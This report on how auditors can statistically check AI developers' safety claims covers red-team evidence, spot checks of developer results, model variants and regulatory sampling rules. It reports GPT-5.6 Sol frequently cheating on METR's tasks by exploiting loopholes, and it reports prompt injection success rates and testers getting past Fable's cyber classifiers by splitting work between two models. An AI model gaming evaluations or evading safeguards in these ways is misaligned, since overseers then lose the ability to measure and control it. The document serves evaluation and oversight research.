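Suppose Kaur hires a red team, a group of people who try to make a model do harm. The team would succeed 90% of the time against a model that has the dangerous ability, and 10% of the time against one that doesn't, perhaps because it sometimes mistakes a useless recipe for a working one. A failure is therefore nine times as likely if the model lacks the ability, with a 90% chance rather than 10%. Kaur calculates that she would need about 4,400 prompts, none of them producing harm, for equally strong evidence that a model's harm rate is 1 in 2,000 rather than 1 in 1,000.

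Suppose a second team also succeeds 90% of the time against dangerous models, but 85% of the time against safe ones. A failure by this team shifts the odds toward safety by a factor of only 1.5. Even five independent failures by this team are weaker evidence than one failure by the first. If a developer reports only that its red team usually breaks dangerous models, readers can't tell which kind of team it has, because the two differ in how often they succeed against safe models.

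These percentages are illustrations. To measure the first, the developer has to try the red team on a reference model known to have the ability. Kaur finds that developers routinely build such models but almost never report the result. Measuring the rate well also takes several attempts. If the team succeeds in all of five trials against the reference model, the developer can be 95% confident only that the team's success rate is above 55%. At 55%, with the same 10% rate against safe models, a failure favours safety by 2 to 1 instead of 9 to 1. The rate against safe models is harder to measure, because the developer needs a model it already knows is safe.

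The auditor must also count independent attempts rather than prompts. A red-teamer who types 100 prompts, each based on the last answer, has made one attempt. To make a second, she or someone else has to start again without using what the first attempt found.

### Similar prompts and repeated runs

Test suites have a milder form of this problem. Their prompts are often variations on a few templates, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ measures how closely the answers within a template agree. With 25 prompts per template and a ρ of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. About 300 clean prompts then give as much evidence as roughly 88 independent ones, and the upper limit on the harm rate rises from 1% to about 3.4%. Kaur treats this correction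 as a rough guide, but a clean result from similar prompts is always weaker evidence than one from the same number of independent prompts.

Repeating a prompt causes the same difficulty, because a model can answer it differently each time. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026; first released in December 2025) reports a test in which four small open models each answered 876 harmful prompts 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Temperature controls how much chance affects the model's choice of words. Another model labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts received more than one label across the 20 runs.

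The results varied more at higher temperatures. At the lowest temperature, which is meant to remove chance entirely, the label still changed for 5% to 12% of prompts over five runs, partly because the labelling model was inconsistent. At the highest, it changed for 13% to 24%. For one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, a single run matched the majority label 92.5% of the time. Larsen recommends one run per prompt at the lowest temperature, three at a low one, and ten when combining results across temperatures.

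Those recommendations suit an auditor who wants to know what a model usually does, but they are less suitable for checking a claim that it never does something. If a model usually refuses a prompt but gives a harmful answer one time in 20, an auditor who runs the prompt ten times has a 60% chance of seeing no harmful answer. She needs 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

Broadwater (2026) reports in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* that models that scored similarly over three runs per prompt at the lowest temperature could have substantially different failure rates when the same prompts were run more times and at higher temperatures. A shallow test might therefore make two models look equally safe when one fails much more often.

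The models in Larsen's study have 7 to 12 billion parameters, so the figures may not apply to the leading commercial models. The instability was concentrated in borderline requests. For Llama, 89% of the prompts about copyrighted text were unstable, but none of the 15 about self-harm were. Refusals may well be steadier for the catastrophic risks that regulators care about most, though 15 prompts are too few to show it.

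An auditor who can collect only a fixed number of answers has to choose between testing more prompts and running each prompt more times. Suppose she collects 3,000 answers by running 300 prompts ten times each. If answers to the same prompt are strongly correlated, with a ρ of 0.5, the divisor is 5.5 and her 3,000 answers give about as much information as 545 independent ones. To estimate the harm rate over a broad range of requests, she should use more prompts and repeat each one less. Repetition makes more sense if she has found a few requests that would be dangerous if they worked even once.

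In either case the result applies only to the kind of prompt she tried. Kaur compared two of the suites with 9,089 questions from real chatbot users. On a measure of shared vocabulary that runs from 0 to 1, prompts within the suites scored 0.18 against each other but only 0.057 against the real questions. This gap is expected, because the suites imitate attackers and most users aren't attackers. Whether the suites resemble real attacks matters more, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of attacks to compare them with.

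### Letting the developer do most of the runs

The developer has usually run thousands of tests before the auditor arrives, and relying on them would save the auditor a lot of work. But developers may be tempted to misrepresent how well their systems perform (Paris, Moon and Guo, 2026, *Don't Trust the Process*). Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, study how an auditor can use a developer's results without trusting them. They draw on a branch of computer science that studies how someone with few resources can question a more powerful party who may be lying.

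Suppose the developer claims that variant 7 gives harmful answers to 2% of one kind of request. The auditor decides to accept the claim if the true rate is within one percentage point of 2%, and to reject it if the rate is more than six points away. Between these limits, either decision is acceptable. The tolerance gap, g, is the distance between the two limits, here five points, or 0.05. The simplest version of the spot check has four steps.

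1. The auditor names about 1/g² test cases at random, which is 400 here.
2. The developer runs them all and reports the outcome of each.
3. The auditor checks that the reported average is close enough to the claim.
4. She picks about 1/g of the cases at random, here 20, runs them herself and compares the outcomes with the report.

Suppose the true rate is 8%, and 32 of the 400 cases produce a harmful answer. The developer can report at most 12 of them to stay within a point of its claim, so it must report at least 20 as harmless. The auditor can treat the report as a list of 400 declared items, 20 of them false. By the formula for the miss probability, 20 reruns have a 65% chance of including at least one false report, and 55 reruns have a 95% chance.

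This works only if the developer reports all 400 outcomes before it learns which ones she will rerun. She must also choose the 400 cases, because the developer would have an incentive to pick easy ones.

The figures of 400 and 20 illustrate how the work scales, but they are too small for a firm guarantee. By chance, the 400 cases may contain a noticeably higher or lower share of harmful answers than such requests produce in general. The proof by Couteau and colleagues uses 11,805 developer runs to keep the chance of a wrong decision below 10%. Part of the tolerance has to cover this chance variation, so the auditor must be able to catch false reports on as few as 1.25% of the cases, which takes about 240 reruns. If she worked alone, the same kind of bound would require about 2,400 runs. The developer's help cuts her runs by about nine tenths, although the developer does more runs than she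 would have done alone.

Couteau and colleagues also describe a version in which the developer first reports only the total, then states how many harmful answers fall in each half of the list. The auditor picks one half at random, and the developer divides that half in the same way. After about nine rounds, a single case is left, and the auditor runs it. If a total is false, the count for at least one of its halves must also be false, so repeating the whole process often enough exposes the lie. The developer sends less data, but the number of test runs is about the same.

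### How little the auditor can do

Couteau and colleagues prove that no scheme of this kind can do much better. The auditor needs a number of runs at least proportional to 1/g, and she and the developer together need a number at least proportional to 1/g². If she makes far fewer than 1/g runs, she will probably not check any of the false reports. The second limit holds even if everyone is honest, because estimating an average to within g takes about 1/g² observations.

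Halving the gap therefore doubles the auditor's work and quadruples the developer's. With a gap of one percentage point, the basic figures rise to 10,000 runs for the developer and 100 for the auditor. With a gap of a tenth of a point, they rise to a million runs for the developer and 1,000 for the auditor.

An honest developer must also accept some risk that the procedure will reject a true claim. Otherwise, the two parties would have to test a fixed share of all possible cases, however many there were.

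The spot check saves few test runs when the claim is that a model never gives a harmful answer, because the auditor can run the tests herself and reject the claim at the first failure. By the rule of three, she needs about 60 runs to rule out a failure rate above 5%, and about 3,000 for a rate above 1 in 1,000. Those numbers are already proportional to 1/g, so the developer's results can't reduce them much. The method helps most with claims about moderate rates, such as how often a chatbot directs distressed users to help, and least with claims about catastrophic harm, which need the most prompts.

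### Real requests and generated ones

The source of the 400 cases also matters. If the claim concerns what real users ask, the auditor has to collect the requests herself. Couteau and colleagues prove that for moderate rates she needs a number of requests proportional to 1/g², however much the developer helps. The developer's help saves her from running and scoring most of them, which is useful if scoring takes an expert an hour, but less useful if the requests are private and hard to obtain.

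The auditor can avoid collecting test requests if both parties accept ones that a public program generates from random numbers. They first fix the model, the program and the scoring rules, and then take the random numbers from a source that neither controls, such as a lottery draw. The developer runs the whole set of test cases. The auditor generates only the cases she wants to rerun, and the number she needs is proportional to 1/g.

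Any number of auditors can check the developer's results on the same set, and the set can support several claims as long as they concern the same answers. In the running example, using 12 scoring rules instead of one raises the number of model runs from 11,805 to 19,757, an increase of two thirds. The set could then support 12 claims about how a variant answers customers, but it couldn't support one claim in each of 12 risk domains, because a test of biological knowledge provides no evidence about cyberattacks.

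Results from testing on generated requests apply only to generated requests. If 5% of real requests are of a kind that the program never produces, the rate of harmful answers in use could be five points higher than the certified rate. The error can be much larger for claims about small groups. If children account for a tenth of the generated requests, and real and generated requests differ by one percentage point overall, a certified rate for children could be wrong by 22 points under the bound that Couteau and colleagues give. Their method provides no way to measure how much real and generated requests differ.

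A certificate also covers only the model the developer ran, so a new variant needs a new check or some reason to think it behaves like the old one. The spot check, the rule of three and Kaur's figures all rely on the model behaving the same way in testing as in use.

### When two scorers disagree

So far, the auditor could identify a false report by comparing it with her own result. This is easy for yes-or-no questions about facts, but people often disagree about whether an answer is harmful. An honest developer may score a vague description of a poison as harmless when the auditor would call it harmful.

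Couteau and colleagues show that their method still works if the gap is more than twice the rate of disagreement. Suppose the two sides disagree about 2% of answers. An honest developer's rate can then look two points worse to the auditor than it should, and a dishonest developer's can look two points better. That leaves only one point of the original five-point gap, so the basic figures rise from 400 developer runs and 20 auditor runs to 10,000 and 500. If the sides disagree about 3% of answers, the method can't verify the claim to within five points, however many tests they run.

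Disagreement of this size is common. Larsen found that two AI models gave the same label to 89.1% of answers. If a developer's and an auditor's scorers disagreed on the remaining 10.9%, the gap would have to exceed 21.8 percentage points. Larsen's models chose from three labels, and might have agreed more often with only two. The calculation also assumes the worst case, in which every disagreement favours the developer. Honest disagreements would partly cancel out, but an auditor can't assume that the developer chose its scorers without regard to the result.

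Random variation in the model has the same effect, because a rerun may give a different answer even if the developer reported the first one correctly. The two sides can reduce this problem by fixing the temperature and the random seed for each case. They also need a written scoring rule with examples, and perhaps a third person to settle disagreements. If both sides score the answers with the same software, they will get the same scores, including any mistakes the software makes.

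A dispute over scoring can greatly change a test's result. In June 2026, METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's "time horizon", the length of software task, in hours of human work, that a model completes half the time. METR estimates this by giving the model more than 100 tasks. But GPT-5.6 Sol cheated often, and at a higher detected rate than any public model METR had tested with the same software.

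METR normally counts a run as a failure if the model breaks the rules or exploits a loophole, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Counted that way, GPT-5.6's time horizon was about 11.3 hours. Counting those runs as successes raised it to more than 270 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, but removed most of the evidence on several long tasks, as R&D World reports. METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

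Suppose the developer had declared that the model's time horizon was below 40 hours. The claim would be true under the first rule and false under the other two, although the model's behaviour was the same. A spot check wouldn't determine whether the claim was true, because the auditor could rerun every task, see the same behaviour as the developer and still not know how to count it.

METR set its standard rule before it started, which prevented it from choosing whichever result it liked, but that didn't make the 11.3 hours reliable. A model that cheats on a task might also have been able to do it honestly, in which case scoring the run as a failure understates its ability. Counting every cheat as a success can overstate its ability, because finding the answer key doesn't show that the model can do the work. Understating ability is the more worrying error when the claim is that a model is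 not dangerously capable.

The choice between these rules depends on what the claim is meant to rule out. If the worry is that a model could replace a skilled programmer, cheating should probably count as failure. If the worry is that it will get around the restrictions people place on it, cheating is evidence of the danger. A developer who writes both the claim and the scoring rule can choose the combination that suits it. Brundage and colleagues recommend letting auditors define the measures and criteria themselves, rather than only validate the ones a company has selected.

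## Can results for one model variant stand for the others?

If a model without safeguards can't write a working cyberattack, the same model with safeguards almost certainly can't either. But if the model with safeguards refuses to write one, an auditor learns little about what it would do without them. So whether one checked claim can stand for the other 19 in its family depends on how the variants differ and on whether the claim is about the model's abilities or its behaviour.

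### Six ways variants differ

A capability claim is about what a model can do when testers try to get its best performance. A refusal claim is about what it does when someone asks for something harmful. The table lists what an auditor might reasonably assume about each before she has any measurements.

| What differs | "The model lacks this dangerous ability" | "The model refuses such requests" |
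|---|---|---|
| Training checkpoint | Holds for earlier checkpoints more safely than for later ones | Test again |
| Fine-tuning | May hold if the new training is unrelated to the risk | Test again |
| Compression | Usually holds | Test again |
| System prompt | Usually holds, if the testers tried good prompts | Test again |
| Tools | Test again, because a tool can supply what the model lacked | Test again |
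| Safeguards | Holds from the unprotected variant to the protected one, but not the other way | Test again |

Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, deserves particular suspicion. In *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) list it with jailbreaking as a way to attack a model's safeguards. They also say that changes such as further training, new tools and more computing power per answer may require a developer to update its safety report.

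Compression stores the numbers inside a model less precisely so that the model costs less to run. It tends to make a model less capable, so a finding that the full model lacks a dangerous ability will normally hold for the compressed one. But compression could also change how often the model refuses requests, and nobody can tell by how much without running the compressed version.

### One model under two names

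Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), they share the same weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Fable is generally available, with extra safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has more permissive safeguards, and for now Anthropic offers it only to approved organisations in the United States, according to eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026).

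Anthropic ran its cyber capability tests on Mythos with the safeguards off. In one test, the model had to turn known crashes in the Firefox browser into working exploits, and it succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts. Fable has the same weights, so it has the same underlying ability.

Fable's conversations are screened for cyber requests by separate programs called classifiers. On most interfaces, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the requests they flag. The classifiers fired consistently in all the cyber capability tests, so Anthropic concludes that Fable gives no more help with cyber tasks than Opus 4.8 and reports no separate capability results for it. The claim "this product helps attackers no more than Opus 4.8 does" may therefore be true of Fable even though it is false of Mythos with its safeguards off.

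The claim about Fable also depends on whether the classifiers still work when people try to evade them. Testers at Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours trying and sent more than 6,500 requests, but never got a complete working exploit from Fable alone. In four sessions they got one by dividing the work between Fable and a weaker model. However, the weaker model supplied the critical steps, and Anthropic expects that such models could do as well unaided. These results are not evidence about Mythos. The four sessions also point to a gap in a portfolio that lists variants one by one, since no line in it covers what a user can do with two models together.

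A finding that a model lacks a capability carries over more easily. Anthropic judges, with some uncertainty, that Mythos falls short of replacing the rare experts needed to develop novel biological or chemical weapons. If that is right, Fable also falls short, because its safeguards only restrict the same abilities. If Mythos had been able to replace those experts, Anthropic would have needed evidence that Fable's safeguards hold.

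### What happens to refusals

Anthropic also measured how much a system prompt changes the results. It sent its models harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, both through the developer API with no system prompt and on the claude.ai website, where the system prompt includes safety instructions. It tested Fable 5.1 without the additional safeguards it applies in production. The table shows the share of answers that didn't help with the harm.

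| Model | No system prompt | claude.ai | Harmful answers divided by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 11.3 |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 2.5 |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 4.2 |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 6.7 |

Fable 5.1 has the worst result without a prompt and is practically tied for the best with one. An auditor who had tested the models only without a prompt would have ranked them wrongly for users of the website. Applying the same correction to every model wouldn't have fixed this, because the prompt cut harmful answers by a factor of 11 in one model and 2.5 in another.

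The effect of the website's prompt also varies by domain. In long conversations about child safety, the share in which Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately throughout rose from 84% to 100% with the prompt. In conversations about elections, it went from 90% to 88%, well within the margin of error. So the result without the prompt carried over to the version with it for elections, but not for child safety.

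Differences in training can matter even more. Anthropic keeps a "helpful-only" variant with reduced harmlessness training, which it uses to measure what the model could do if it didn't refuse. When Anthropic told this variant to run simulated political manipulation campaigns on social media, the variant scored a median of 29.5 out of 32 in one scenario and 28.5 in the other. The fully trained variant refused to take part.

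Other results were similar across models. Mythos 5 and its successor, Mythos 5.1, both refused 85.71% of 112 harmful tasks that involved operating a computer, and they refused 90.7% and 90.3% of malicious coding requests, respectively. But the share of harmless responses to single requests without a system prompt fell from 97.09% to 94.67%, and the success rate on the Firefox test rose from 88.4% to 98.0%. An auditor who compared the two models only on the computer tasks might have concluded that nothing had changed.

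### What happens when safeguards change

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that a model will read, such as a web page or an email. Gray Swan, a security company, ran an automated attacker against Anthropic's models in 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. Without Anthropic's detectors for these attacks, 9.26% of attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded, including at least one in each of 31 scenarios. With the detectors, 2.05% succeeded, including at least one in each of 18 scenarios.

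The detectors didn't help every variant. With Sonnet 5's "thinking" mode off, attacks succeeded 0.15% of the time without the detectors and 0.20% with them. Out of 8,000 attempts, that is about 12 successes against 16, so the difference is probably due to chance. But a developer would have been wrong to assume that the detectors would cut successful attacks on Sonnet by the same factor as on Fable.

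Passing requests to an older model also changes the variant, and in one test this did not noticeably raise the rate of successful attacks. On a fixed set of injection attacks, classifiers sent 23% of Fable 5.1's runs to an older fallback model. Attacks succeeded in 1 of those 1,653 runs, compared with 4 of the 5,471 that Fable handled itself. The two rates are almost the same, but with only one success, the true rate for the fallback runs could be as high as 0.29%. The two groups also contained different kinds of task, because the classifiers chose which runs to pass on.

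In a broader audit of the models' behaviour, Fable scored slightly worse on several measures when it fell back to an older model, because the older model was less well behaved. Anthropic points out that the older model is also less capable of helping with serious harm. This safeguard can therefore strengthen a claim about dangerous help while weakening a claim about good conduct.

An auditor can measure the effect of fine-tuning or compression by giving the same prompts to both variants. Suppose she uses 3,000 harmful prompts, and the full model gives harmful answers to 30 and the compressed model to 48. Both models fail on 18 of the same prompts, which don't help her measure the difference between them. The compressed model alone fails on 30 prompts, and the full model alone fails on 12. If compression had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 1% of the time, so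 she can be fairly confident that compression weakened the refusals. She would need more prompts to tell whether the rate of harmful answers had risen by a fifth or had doubled.

### "Similarly safe or safer"

The EU's Code of Practice lets a developer rely on an earlier assessment when a new model is close enough to an old one. The Code is voluntary, and the European Commission says its safety chapter is relevant only to the small number of providers with the most advanced models. A signatory may treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" when compared with a "safe reference model". It compares them separately for each systemic risk and model version, so a variant might qualify for manipulation but not for biological weapons.

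The reference model must have completed the full risk assessment with an acceptable result, and the EU's AI Office must have received the report, unless the model was on the market before the chapter appeared in July 2025. In either case, the developer must know the reference model well and have no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. The Code assumes that developers know their own models well.

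To qualify by comparison with the reference, the new model has to meet three conditions:

1. After looking for risks, the developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference on any relevant lightweight benchmark, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard small gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk.
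3. The developer knows of no difference in design, capabilities, tendencies, tools or safeguards that it could reasonably expect to increase the risk materially, and has no other reason to think the risk has grown.

The developer must also allow a safety margin for measurement errors and missing information, and explain in its report to the AI Office how the model meets the conditions.

This status mainly removes outside scrutiny. Before release, the developer doesn't have to bring in independent evaluators for the risk in question. After release, it doesn't have to give independent researchers free access to the model, its reasoning or its least protected version to study that risk. If the model qualifies for every risk the developer has identified, the developer can also skip the report updates otherwise required every six months for its most capable models. It doesn't have to publish a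 summary of its safety report either, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* also notes. The developer still has to identify risks, run its own evaluations and update the report if something undermines its case for safety.

If the reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or to complete the work it skipped. The dependent model can stay on the market in the meantime, which seems lenient if the reference model lost its status because somebody found a serious danger in it.

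A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, calls the clause "pretty broad ranging". His example is a developer that trains three sizes of Claude (Opus, Sonnet and Haiku) together, shows that Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to Sonnet. Using Opus's results for Sonnet is plausible for capability, since Sonnet 5 scored lower than Opus 5 in both of Anthropic's influence campaign tests. Refusals are less predictable. Sonnet 5 refused 84.68% of the harmful computer tasks and Opus 5 93.75%, but Sonnet refused malicious coding requests more often (90.7% compared with 83.6%).

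Whether a model meets the benchmark condition also depends heavily on the choice of benchmark. On the fixed set of injection attacks, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1 and 4.8% against Opus 5, so Fable looks safer. But in the 40 coding scenarios without the detectors, 9.26% of attempts succeeded on Fable and 2.68% on Opus 5 in thinking mode. Requiring the new model to do no worse on all the relevant benchmarks helps, but the developer initially decides which ones are relevant.

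Lightweight benchmarks may also be too small to reveal that a model is noticeably more dangerous than its reference. Suppose each model solves about 30% of a set of 200 tasks. The difference between their scores then has a margin of error of about nine percentage points. Reducing that to two points would take roughly 4,000 tasks, and the benchmark would no longer be lightweight if each task took an agent an hour.

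Small increases can also add up. The Code doesn't expressly prevent a model that qualified by comparison from serving as the reference for the next one, as long as the reference model completed the required assessment. If each release scored one point higher than the last, the tenth would be ten points above the model that outside evaluators tested, even though no single increase looked material. Comparing every new model with the one that outside evaluators tested would prevent this.

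Under these conditions, the Claude model Fable could hardly serve as the reference for Mythos, the other Claude model, in cyber offence, because the known difference in safeguards makes Mythos riskier. Mythos is a better candidate as the reference for Fable, but it doesn't qualify automatically. Samwald and colleagues count a model's release strategy and number of users among the sources of risk, so a decision that Mythos is acceptable for a few vetted organisations doesn't show that Fable is acceptable for everyone.

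In the running example, a developer might have one variant fully assessed in all 12 domains and declare the other 19 similarly safe. This would produce 12 full assessments and 228 comparisons. Each comparison is a declared claim that may be false, so the auditor still has a portfolio of 240 claims. But the comparisons take less work to check, and she can sample them at random. The EU's medical device groups involve no such comparison, because a shared product code is enough to put two devices in the same family.

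### Twenty variants that count as one, or as three

How much we learn from checking a second claim in a family depends on how closely the claims' outcomes agree. The correlation ρ (rho) measures this agreement. It is 0 if one claim's outcome gives no information about another's and 1 if all the claims in a family are true or false together.

Suppose an auditor uses m claims from one family to estimate how often such claims are false. If each outcome has variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

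(σ²/m) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

For k independent claims it would be σ²/k. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent claims that carry the same information:

k = m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The correction for similar prompts in a test suite also applies to model variants. With ρ = 0.9, 20 variants are equivalent to 20/18.1, or about 1.1, independent variants. With ρ = 0.3, they are equivalent to 20/6.7, or about 3. The table shows how much each further check adds.

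| Claims checked in a family of 20 | Worth, if ρ = 0.1 | Worth, if ρ = 0.3 | Worth, if ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 6.9 | 3.0 | 1.1 |

If ρ is 0.9, the auditor should check one claim per family and spend the remaining time on other families or on testing that one claim more thoroughly. If ρ is 0.3, one check provides a third of the information available in the family, and five provide about three quarters. If the 12 families are independent of each other, all 240 claims together provide as much information as about 13 independent claims when ρ is 0.9 and about 36 when ρ is 0.3.

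These figures apply to estimating a rate, and they can make one check seem more reassuring than it is. Suppose each claim has probability p of being false. If the auditor checks one claim and finds it true, the probability that another claim in the same family is false falls from p to p(1 − ρ). If p is 10%, that probability falls to 1% when ρ is 0.9, but only to 7% when ρ is 0.3.

Extra checks reduce the risk slowly when the correlation is weak. In the beta-binomial, a common statistical model, each family has its own failure rate. With p at 10% and ρ at 0.3, the chance that the next claim is false is 4.4% after three clean checks and 1.1% after 19. Even 1.1% may be too high for a claim about biological weapons, and if so, the auditor has to check the claim itself.

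### Measuring the correlation

An auditor who checks one claim per model family cannot estimate ρ, the correlation between outcomes within a family, because she never sees two outcomes from the same family. If she checks two per family, she can estimate ρ from the number of families in which both claims are false. If 10% of all claims are false, she should find about one such family in 100 when outcomes are independent, four when ρ is 0.3, and nine when ρ is 0.9.

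With only 12 families, the number of double failures is weak evidence about ρ. The chance of seeing none is 89% if the outcomes are independent, 64% if ρ is 0.3 and 32% if it is 0.9. To estimate ρ, a regulator would have to combine results from many audits, or use the developer's own test scores for all 20 variants after confirming that they are genuine. Scores help because they show how closely variants agree even when none of them fails. Until someone has done this, an auditor who sets ρ at 0.9 is basing most of her conclusion on an assumption.

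One value of ρ is unlikely to suit every kind of claim. Anthropic's results suggest that variants with the same weights would have very similar results on capability but much less similar results on refusals, so the auditor could group variants into different families for each kind of claim. Suppose the 20 variants consist of four sets of weights, each with five arrangements of safeguards. She might test capability only on the least protected variant of each set of weights, which takes four checks per domain, or 48 in all. Refusals would need a separate sample that covers all 20 variants.

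Even when the measured correlation between variants is high, the auditor still has to choose which one to check at random. A developer who could predict the choice could prepare that variant with special care and neglect the rest.

### Is it the same model?

All of this requires the auditor to know which variant produced a result, and names can be ambiguous even within one document. In parts of Anthropic's system card, "Mythos 5.1" means the model without a system prompt and "Fable 5.1" means the model on claude.ai, but in the cyber chapter the two names refer to different safeguards. A note beneath one elections table explains that Anthropic obtained the claude.ai score listed for Mythos 5.1 with Fable 5.1. Gray Swan also discovered that some earlier test runs it had labelled "without thinking" had used thinking, because the default setting had changed.

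After release, the provider may also change the model behind a name, as DeepSeek did. *Model Equality Testing* (2024), by Gao and colleagues, offers a statistical test for such changes. The auditor collects answers to the same prompts from a trusted reference and from the public service, then tests whether both sets could have come from the same source. She doesn't need access to either model's internals, so she could use saved answers from her original evaluation as the reference.

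Gao and colleagues compare the reference answers with the service's answers using maximum mean discrepancy, a measure calculated from the similarity between pairs of answers. Similarity can be scored, for example, by how many positions contain the same character. Suppose the average similarity is 0.60 between two reference answers, 0.62 between two answers from the service, and 0.55 between one of each. The discrepancy is 0.60 + 0.62 − 2 × 0.55, or 0.12. If the models were identical, it would be close to zero. To test whether 0.12 could be due to chance, the auditor can shuffle the labels "reference" and "service" a thousand times and recalculate the discrepancy each time. If she flags a provider only when the original value exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones, she will wrongly accuse about 5% of honest providers.

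*DiFR* (2025) describes a later method by Zhu and colleagues, the rank-based uniformity test. For each prompt, the auditor takes one answer from the service and typically 100 from a reference model she runs. She scores each answer by how highly the reference model ranks the words in it, and notes where the service's answer falls among the 100. If the models are the same, the service's answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in that ranking. The method requires the reference model's internal word probabilities, so it is suitable when anyone can download the model or the auditor has inside access.

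A simplified version shows how sample size affects the errors. If the models are identical, the service's answer should fall in the lowest tenth on about 10% of prompts. Suppose the auditor uses 100 prompts, which takes 100 answers from the service and 10,000 from the reference. She raises an alarm if 16 or more of the service's answers fall in the lowest tenth. She will accuse an honest provider 4% of the time. If the provider has switched to a model whose answers fall there 20% of the time, she will miss the switch 13% of the time. But if the new model's answers fall there 12% of the time, she will catch the switch in 14% of tests. To catch this smaller change as reliably as the larger one, she needs about 2,000 prompts.

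False alarms accumulate across variants, as they do across claims. If each test has a 4% chance of wrongly flagging a genuine variant, testing 20 genuine variants gives a 56% chance of at least one false alarm. The verifier should therefore repeat any test that raises an alarm.

An alarm doesn't show that the served model is dangerous. The provider may have compressed the model or changed the system prompt, and either could alter the wording of answers without affecting safety, so the auditor has to repeat the safety tests to find out. A pass covers only the prompts the auditor chose, and the two variants may still behave differently on other subjects. A comparison based on ordinary questions would probably find Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 identical, because the safeguards that separate them rarely act on such questions. The auditor would learn nothing about how each responds to a request for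 an exploit.

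## What do AI laws and audit schemes ask to be checked today?

China's national standard for generative AI services describes a safety test in which the assessor picks at least 1,000 questions from a list of risky ones, and the model must answer at least 90% of them acceptably. These numbers mostly concern how thoroughly to test a single service. Illinois passed the first American law to require independent audits of leading AI developers, but the law has no numbers and lets the auditor decide how much to check. If a developer made 240 safety claims, neither the standard nor the law would set how many of them somebody must examine.

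### China's sampling rules

A company that files a generative AI service with the Chinese authorities is expected to assess its safety and submit a report. The first detailed instructions were the *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) from TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards. For each provision, the company declares that it conforms, that it doesn't, or that the provision doesn't apply, and explains why. It can hire an outside agency or assess itself. If it assesses itself, its legal representative and the people responsible for the safety and legal parts of the assessment must sign the report.

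Most of the numbers carried over into the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard that took effect on 1 November 2025. The table shows its main sampling rules. An item is acceptable if it contains none of 31 listed risks, which include inciting subversion of the state, discrimination and breach of privacy.

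| What the assessor samples at random | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items for each medium, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of all items for each medium | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to risky questions, checked by people | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Answers to risky questions, checked by software | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
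| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5% |

The 2024 document made its sample sizes mandatory. The 2025 standard puts them in an appendix marked "for reference", although its main text still requires at least 90% of the model's answers to be acceptable. The sample size matters as much as the pass mark. A model that answers 90 out of 100 questions acceptably could be failing on as many as 16% of such questions, at 95% confidence. With 900 acceptable answers out of 1,000, that upper limit falls to 11.7%.

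Passing the 1,000-question check therefore supports the claim that the model gives unacceptable answers to no more than about 12% of such questions. The next table shows how often models with different failure rates would pass if the questions are selected at random from the relevant kind.

| True share of unacceptable answers | Chance of passing with 1,000 questions |
|---|---|
| 8% | 99% |
| 9% | 88% |
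| 10% | 53% |
| 11% | 17% |
| 12% | 3% |

The check distinguishes well between a model that fails 8% of the time and one that fails 12% of the time, but for serious harms either rate would be alarming. A service that received a million such questions a month and failed on 8% of them would almost always pass the check, while giving 80,000 unacceptable answers a month.

Because the result is averaged over 31 risks, a model can also pass while failing completely on some of them. The appendix recommends a bank of at least 2,000 questions, with at least 50 for each risk in the first two groups (political and social harms, and discrimination) and at least 20 for each of the other 14. Those 14 include breach of privacy and danger to someone's physical or mental health. Suppose five of the 14 have 20 questions each, and a model fails all 100 of those questions but no others. It is certain to pass,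 because a sample of 1,000 can't contain more than 100 failures. The refusal test might not catch the problem either, since it only has to cover the first two groups.

The company normally builds the question bank itself, so it could write easy questions even if the assessor draws from the bank at random. The standard also suggests that companies use a bank of risky test questions to improve the model and then test it again. If a company trained and assessed its model on the same questions, the result would reveal little about how the model answers other people's questions.

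The list of 31 risks leaves out some of the dangers that concern Western regulators most. In 2024 TC260 told companies to pay attention to AI that might write malware or help create biological or chemical weapons. The list doesn't name either danger, so a company could run the whole test without asking about them.

### What the Chinese rules guarantee about data and records

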